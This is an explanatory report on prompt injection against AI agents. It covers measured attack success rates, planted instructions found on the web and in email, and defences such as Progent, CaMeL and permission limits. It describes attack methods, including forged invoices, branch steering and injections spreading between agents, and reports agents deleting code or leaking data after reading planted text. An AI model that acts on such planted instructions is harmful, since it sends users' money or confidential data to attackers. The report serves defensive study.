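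The September card also covers tests by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. The company trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models used step-by-step reasoning. Professional attackers wrote the attacks for the browsing test. The safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction. The browsing test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic calls the probes and classifier together auto mode.

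| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Fable 5.1, no added safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.09% | 0% | 2.64% | 0% |

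The two coding rows use the same models and scenarios. The only difference is that Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks, which raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 percent to over 90 percent. The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario.

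Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. A real attacker would not know the victim's exact task, but could practise on common ones, such as reviewing a proposed change. An attack trained that way would probably succeed less than 90 percent of the time and more often than an untrained one, but neither test measures by how much.

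Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 happened when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic runs a classifier meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests it flags. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In July, before the test included this hand-over, the older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was only 0.56 percent.

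A safeguard against one kind of misuse therefore made another easier. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact. The zero for Fable 5.1 alone is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier had already sent the requests that most resembled hacking to the older model, and those may have carried the most effective attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the requests sent to the older model were no more likely than the rest to lead to a successful attack.

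The newest models also did not always resist attacks best. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and cheaper model, far less often than against Opus 5. Probes lowered Sonnet 5's rate only to 15.76 percent, so the two models were almost equally vulnerable with safeguards on.

Later releases appear to have continued the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported a large improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5, released in October. Haiku 5.5 also rarely acted on planted notes in Motwani's memory experiment.

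The detailed figures don't cover the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are newer than any of the rival models in these comparisons. A rate measured on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.7 Flash may not hold for their successors.

### Whether some products are nearly secure

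In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, he published *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The evidence for optimism comes mainly from tests of browser agents. In Anthropic's July test, without safeguards, texts written by professional attackers succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7 percent against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and none succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 either. In the September test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

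The combination should be stronger than either part, because the probes examine what comes in and the action classifier examines what the agent is about to do. An attacker has to write text that looks harmless, leads to an action that looks harmless, and also fools the model. These three checks probably do not fail independently, since a request that looks like ordinary work may pass all three for the same reason. An attack that passes each check one time in ten would therefore probably get through more often than once in a thousand attempts, which is the rate if the checks failed independently.

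The result of zero successful attacks applies to the whole product with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even a perfect score on 129 scenarios can't rule out a low rate of successful attacks. If attacks could succeed in 2 percent of comparable scenarios, a test of this size would still have about a 7 percent chance of finding none.

How Anthropic obtained the attacks matters more. According to the September card, attackers developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. That description suggests that nobody revised an attack after it failed against Fable 5.1 or auto mode. In coding, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate from under 3 percent to over 90 percent, but the browsing test has had no comparable second round.

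These benchmarks also mainly cover planted instructions and may not cover agent data injection, which, according to Choi, still worked on Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8. The competition included only harmful actions that were clearly against the user's wishes, so it left out cases such as the inflated refund.

The claim that the problem is nearly solved is therefore reasonable for Anthropic's browser agents with auto mode on, when the planted instructions are of known kinds. It is not reasonable for Anthropic's coding agents, which the stronger attacker beat in at least 35 of 40 scenarios even with probes. The coding test did not include the action classifier, so the complete product may do better, but the browsing figure is not a reliable guide for a company deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' code.

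In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing attack success rates broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Companies using other developers' agents have less data to judge them by. Publishing these rates can make a company look worse than its competitors. A VentureBeat headline featured the 31.5 percent figure for Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic's customers always have some safeguards on, and the same attacks had succeeded in only 0.08 percent of attempts with auto mode.

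### Attacks found in use

Tests measure what happens when someone attacks an agent, but not how often anyone does. To establish that, an investigator would have to take three steps, each harder to document than the one before: find text that someone planted for an agent to read, show that an agent acted on it, and show that somebody lost money, data or time as a result.

Most of the evidence from ordinary use consists only of the planted text. Unit 42, Google and the security company Zscaler have each surveyed the web for planted instructions. In October 2026, Barracuda, which sells email security, reported on hidden text in phishing emails. Spammers have long hidden text in emails to confuse filters, so an investigator has to read the text to tell whether it targets an AI assistant.

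A scan of 217 million web responses found 30 attempts to plant commands in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before a page, which browsers do not display. That is about one in seven million responses. This rate applies only to headers, where few agents are likely to look, and planted commands may be much more common in the pages themselves.

Such a count is also a poor measure of an individual user's risk. Attackers put their text where they expect agents to find it, such as in the documentation of a popular library, so a single page that thousands of agents read could matter more than thousands of pages they never visit.

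Surveys also detect some attacks more reliably than others. Searching hundreds of millions of pages requires an automatic filter, and one that wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of 217 million harmless responses would produce about 21,700 false alarms. Researchers can keep that number manageable by searching for blunt, distinctive wording, but they will then miss the plant seller who presents his offer as a deadline and the forged record that contains no instruction. The count is therefore a minimum, and it is least complete for attacks tailored to the agent.

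There is much less evidence that agents act on planted text outside tests. Some coding agents did not block the jqwik maintainer's instruction to delete code. Microsoft found promotional prompts from real companies, but did not report how many assistants saved the recommendations or how many users later followed them.

Confirmed harm is even rarer from the attacks that researchers have disclosed. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak or the AI Now Institute's attack on coding agents against real victims. Criminals may not need these methods while ordinary phishing still works on people.

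But victims of a concealed attack would not know to report it. A company that found its files missing could blame a careless employee or a faulty program, and the incident would never enter the statistics on prompt injection.

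## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

A company can limit the harm from an attack even if it never notices the attack. If the office worker's assistant can send money only to accounts the company has approved, an attacker gains little by getting it to accept a fake invoice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, calls such measures execution-level defences because they restrict what the agent does without changing the model.

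### What each defence separates

An attack works when an agent confuses two things, such as a stranger's text and a user's instruction. Each defence tries to keep a pair like this separate. The table follows an analysis by Choi and colleagues and includes model training for comparison.

| Defence | What it separates | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to rank instructions by source | Instructions from data | Trusted data mixed with untrusted data |
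| Fixing a plan before reading outside data | The choice of steps from outside data | The details that fill in each step |
| Restricting tools by policy | Permitted tool calls from forbidden ones | Harmful calls that the policy permits |
| Splitting the work between two models | The model that chooses actions from outside text | The values that the other model extracts from that text |
| Data flow tracking | Values of different origin | Uses of data that no rule covers |
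| Randomised identifiers | Real field names and identifiers from imitations | False content, and text without named fields |
| Stripping special characters | The content of a field from the marks around it | Some forged web page elements |

Training works well against the attacks it covers. For GPT-5.2, those included planted instructions but not forged records. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models to tell trusted from untrusted data, which is not a goal of current training.

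An agent can plan its steps from the user's request before it reads anything a stranger wrote, so that an email cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox. But if one of the steps is to pay the account named in an emailed invoice, the email still supplies the account number. IsolateGPT, which plans in advance, lowered the success rate of agent data injection only from 49.1 to 40.7 percent. A plan that also fixed every account number and address would be safer, but the agent could then make little use of what it read.

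A policy can restrict those details as well as the tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.

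A separate program, which settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while changes that add any need approval. A planted instruction might lead the model to propose a rule that allows email to a stranger, but the program would classify this as a new permission. In the researchers' tests on *AgentDojo*, 6 percent of updates needed approval, and attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time, down from 39.9 percent without Progent.

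Choi and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.2 percent against forged records with Progent. An attacker who forges a record often needs no new permission, because he changes the details of an action the agent is already allowed to take.

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. It puts its answer into a named variable, which the privileged model can tell the software to show to the user without reading the contents itself. This stops a planted instruction from choosing the agent's actions. But the quarantined model can still extract the wrong address from an email, and the privileged model will use that address without seeing it.

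### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a tag on a piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system handles a request:

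1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter stores each result in a variable and tags it with its source. The privileged model does not see the result.
4. When the program needs a detail from outside text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set form, such as an email address.
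5. The interpreter tags that answer with the sources of everything that went into it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the rules for that tool. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The program fixes which actions the agent can take, as in other systems that plan ahead. The tags also control the data in those actions, based on where the data has been and regardless of a model's assessment of it.

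Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the arithmetic of such labels, which they use in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each value carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. If the software computes z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where ⊔ selects the more restrictive of the two labels, so that T ⊔ U = U. One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted.

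A second kind of label lists the people who may read a value. When the software makes a new value from two others, it keeps only the names on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of the two.

The model decides to make a tool call in a context with label ℓ, and each argument i of the call has a label ℓ_i. The call goes ahead only if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every argument, where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than" and each π is the most restrictive label that the rule accepts. Kolluri and colleagues argue that two rules are enough for most practical cases. The first requires the decision to take an action with real consequences to be made in a trusted context. The second allows a message to go out if all its recipients have the right to read its contents.

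### An invoice with the wrong account number

Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to pay the latest invoice from the company's cleaning firm. An attacker has emailed her a forged record that a model will read as an invoice from that firm, with the attacker's account number on it.

The privileged model, which receives only her request, writes a program that fetches recent mail, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number from the cleaning firm's invoice, and calls the payment tool. The quarantined model reads the mail, mistakes the forgery for the real invoice and returns the attacker's account number. The number is in the right format, so nothing looks wrong yet.

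Meanwhile, the interpreter has tagged the number as coming from email. Before it calls the payment tool, it applies the company's payment rules.

| Part of the payment | Where it came from | What the company's rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the payee | The worker's request | The user must supply it | Pass |
| Amount, £480 | Email | Any source, up to £500 | Pass |
| Account number | Email | The user or the company's supplier list must supply it | Stop |

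The payment stops even though the forgery fooled the model and no part of the system detected it. The interpreter does not need to judge whether the email is genuine or who wrote it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a formal language to prove properties of them, gives a similar example. A quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address stays untrusted wherever the program uses it.

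The same rule would stop a payment on the real invoice, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. The company can avoid this by having the program look up the cleaning firm's number in its supplier list. The payment would then go through, because the payee's name came from the worker and the number from the company's own records. A person would still need to check a new supplier's first invoice, preferably by telephone rather than by rereading the email.

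The rule protects the amount less well. It accepts any amount up to £500, so a dishonest cleaning firm could email an inflated bill within that limit. A stricter rule could require the amount to match a purchase order, if the company keeps them.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks its rules against each tool call as it happens, and that such rules cannot naturally express a requirement on the whole task, such as that every payment eventually produces a receipt.

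### What the protection costs

Choi and colleagues measured how much these defences reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks, using their version of *AgentDojo* with GPT-5.2 as the model. The attack figures cover 108 agent data injections, apparently with one attempt at each. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
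|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomised field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict | 0% | 36.5% |

No attacks succeeded under CaMeL Strict. Those that still succeeded under Progent mostly changed details that its rules did not restrict, while those that succeeded under randomisation mostly added false items to lists that the agent processed as a whole. Progent and randomisation differ by only about seven attacks out of 108, which is too few to rank one above the other.

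CaMeL Strict prevented every attack but completed only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 for the unprotected agent. Strict mode completes fewer tasks partly because it also tracks indirect influence. For example, if a program makes a payment only when an email contains the word "approved", the payment depends on the email even though none of the payment details come from it. Choi and colleagues also extended the rules to cover the agent's final answer, which may have blocked some harmless answers based on outside text.

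Two less strict versions of CaMeL show how much depends on the labels. With the two models but no rules about data, 25.0 percent of the attacks succeeded. In normal mode, which has such rules, 23.1 percent still succeeded because the software lost the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response. Without that label, the payment to the attacker isn't stopped. A design's guarantee holds for a product only if the code implements the design correctly. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

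Randomisation reduces the agent's usefulness much less because it does not restrict what the agent does with data. The software adds an unpredictable code to each field's name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. In Choi and colleagues' simpler test, which left out the agent, this cut the success rate of forged JSON records from at least 31.3 percent to at most 3.0 percent. Guessing the code correctly did not help the attacker, although it did on web pages, so the code's secrecy cannot fully explain the drop. The added instruction may itself have made the model less likely to accept forged records.

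Stripping special characters stopped nearly all the forged JSON records too, but it damaged legitimate data. Because models accept many imitations of the real punctuation, the software has to remove a wide range of characters, including some that web addresses and file paths need. On JSON, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 81.2–84.8 percent to 67.9–72.3 percent. On web page data, it fell from at least 97.8 percent to 67.2–80.6 percent, and up to 26.7 percent of attacks still worked.

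### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual way of measuring the loss. Tests count a task as failed if a protected agent stops to ask for approval, but let the unprotected agent act without asking, although products such as GitHub Copilot ask users to approve most actions that change anything. A fairer comparison would count how many tasks each agent can finish with the same number of approvals. The objection probably also applies to the 36.5 percent figure for CaMeL Strict.

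The researchers made this comparison on *AgentDojo* with OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model. When nobody was available to approve actions, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 percent of the tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Their new agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1 percent.

Prudentia improves on FIDES by telling the planning model about the rules, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. For example, it avoids opening untrusted text when it can pass the text along unread. It can also ask the user to confirm that a whole document is trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks.

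These results assume that the user always rejects an attack, which seems unlikely given the experiments with human approval. Mistakes can also do more harm when users vouch for whole documents. If a user wrongly approves an email with a planted instruction, the whole email becomes trusted, and the rules will not stop the resulting actions.

Better models may recover some of the loss without any change to the design, because a planner has to anticipate results it cannot see. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran groups of agents through 112 professional tasks with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For these results, the researchers had to describe the exact form of every tool's output in advance. They also switched off the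 rules about data, so the tests excluded the part of CaMeL that stops forged records and much of what lowers completion rates under CaMeL Strict.

The same study found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. In one test, three agents each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The third agent's planner treated the whole message, including the summary, as its user's request. The summary contained an instruction planted in the database, so the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

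Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group is open to this failure if even one tool returns untrusted text. To fix this, they give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of instructions. Across 949 planted-instruction attacks on each of the five models, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the two channels. The extra channel lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points.

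Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks in *AgentDojo*. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

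An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices. Rules about data are difficult to apply here because the same click can accept a cookie or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers compared the picture of the page with its code and used a second model as a further check. Such checks reduce the risk but do not rule out the attack.

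*INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agent's usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, and its version of CaMeL kept the idea of a fixed policy but not the full system with its interpreter and quarantined model. The result still suggests that it is harder to write a rule describing proper use of a command line, which can do almost anything, than of a payment tool, which does one thing.

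Mostly the simpler parts of these designs have reached products. ChatGPT Atlas randomises the identifiers of page elements, and GitHub Copilot Chat separates tools that only read from tools that need approval. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which developers use to build agents, but tested it on benchmark tasks, not with customers. The published figures for CaMeL and FIDES also come from benchmarks.

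### Better-trained models or guaranteed limits

Researchers disagree about whether these defences are worth building. *ReasAlign* (2026) accepts that system-level defences work but argues that their elaborate policies make them expensive to deploy, and proposes training models to reason about injected text instead. In *Spider-Sense*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that compulsory checks at every step slow an agent down and interrupt harmless work. Their agent watches for signs of danger itself and triggers a closer inspection only when it detects one, which added 8.3 percent to its running time.

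Results for recent models partly support this side. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test with no added defence, and *INFUSE* found that a model trained against injection did better than the model it was based on. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that their result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. An agent that inspects only what seems dangerous would also have little reason to inspect a forged record, which looks like any other.

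Willison argues that a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks fails by the standards of computer security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1 percent. Kolluri and colleagues similarly conclude that training cannot provide the certainty needed before an agent handles money or confidential files, citing adaptive attacks that got past a combination of two training methods every time.

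Kolluri and colleagues, however, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy, so their guarantee does not cover a malicious tool description. CaMeL's designers say that prompt injection remains unsolved, partly because users would have to write and maintain policies and might tire of approving exceptions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also calls policy writing an open problem. It describes limited permissions as necessary but recommends that developers combine them with defences that separate instructions from data.

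That combination fits the evidence better than either position alone. A rule about account numbers is easy to state, and a mistaken payment is expensive, so a firm limit makes sense there. A rule for summarising the morning's mail is much harder to write, because nearly every sentence comes from an outsider and blocking untrusted text would leave almost nothing to summarise. For that kind of work, users still depend on the model's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides responsibility in a similar way, saying that developers have more work to do against prompt injection and that companies using agents can meanwhile rely on sandboxes, limited permissions and audit logs.

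### Official guidance

Government agencies mostly recommend limits that do not depend on the model. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises developers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. By that standard, the office worker's assistant should probably not be paying invoices.

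*NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that NIST, the US standards agency, planned to extend its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems to AI, including agents. The joint guidance also refers organisations to NIST's work on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request for access, even from programs already inside the network. It recommends OWASP's Generative AI Security Project for help in working out what could go wrong. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks prompt injection as the leading risk for applications built on language models.

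The agencies agree that an agent should have as few permissions as possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's advice to grant only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The joint guidance adds that software should check permissions each time an agent acts, because an agent checked only at the start may keep using a permission it should have lost.

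To keep private data away from outside content, David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The plant seller cannot read the company's files, so an assistant reading his email should not be able to read them either. EchoLeak would have failed under this rule because it needed a stranger's email and confidential information in the same context. The rule would also prevent some useful work, such as answering a customer's question from internal records, unless a separate agent or a person handled the private part.

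The joint guidance calls for human approval of actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should keep the list short, because people readily approve requests after seeing dozens of them.

Logs should record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and be stored where the agent cannot alter them. They can help before an attack succeeds as well as afterwards. David C points out that an attacker will usually have to refine his text, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal him while he is still experimenting. The office worker's employer will not see those failures if the attacker practises on his own subscription.
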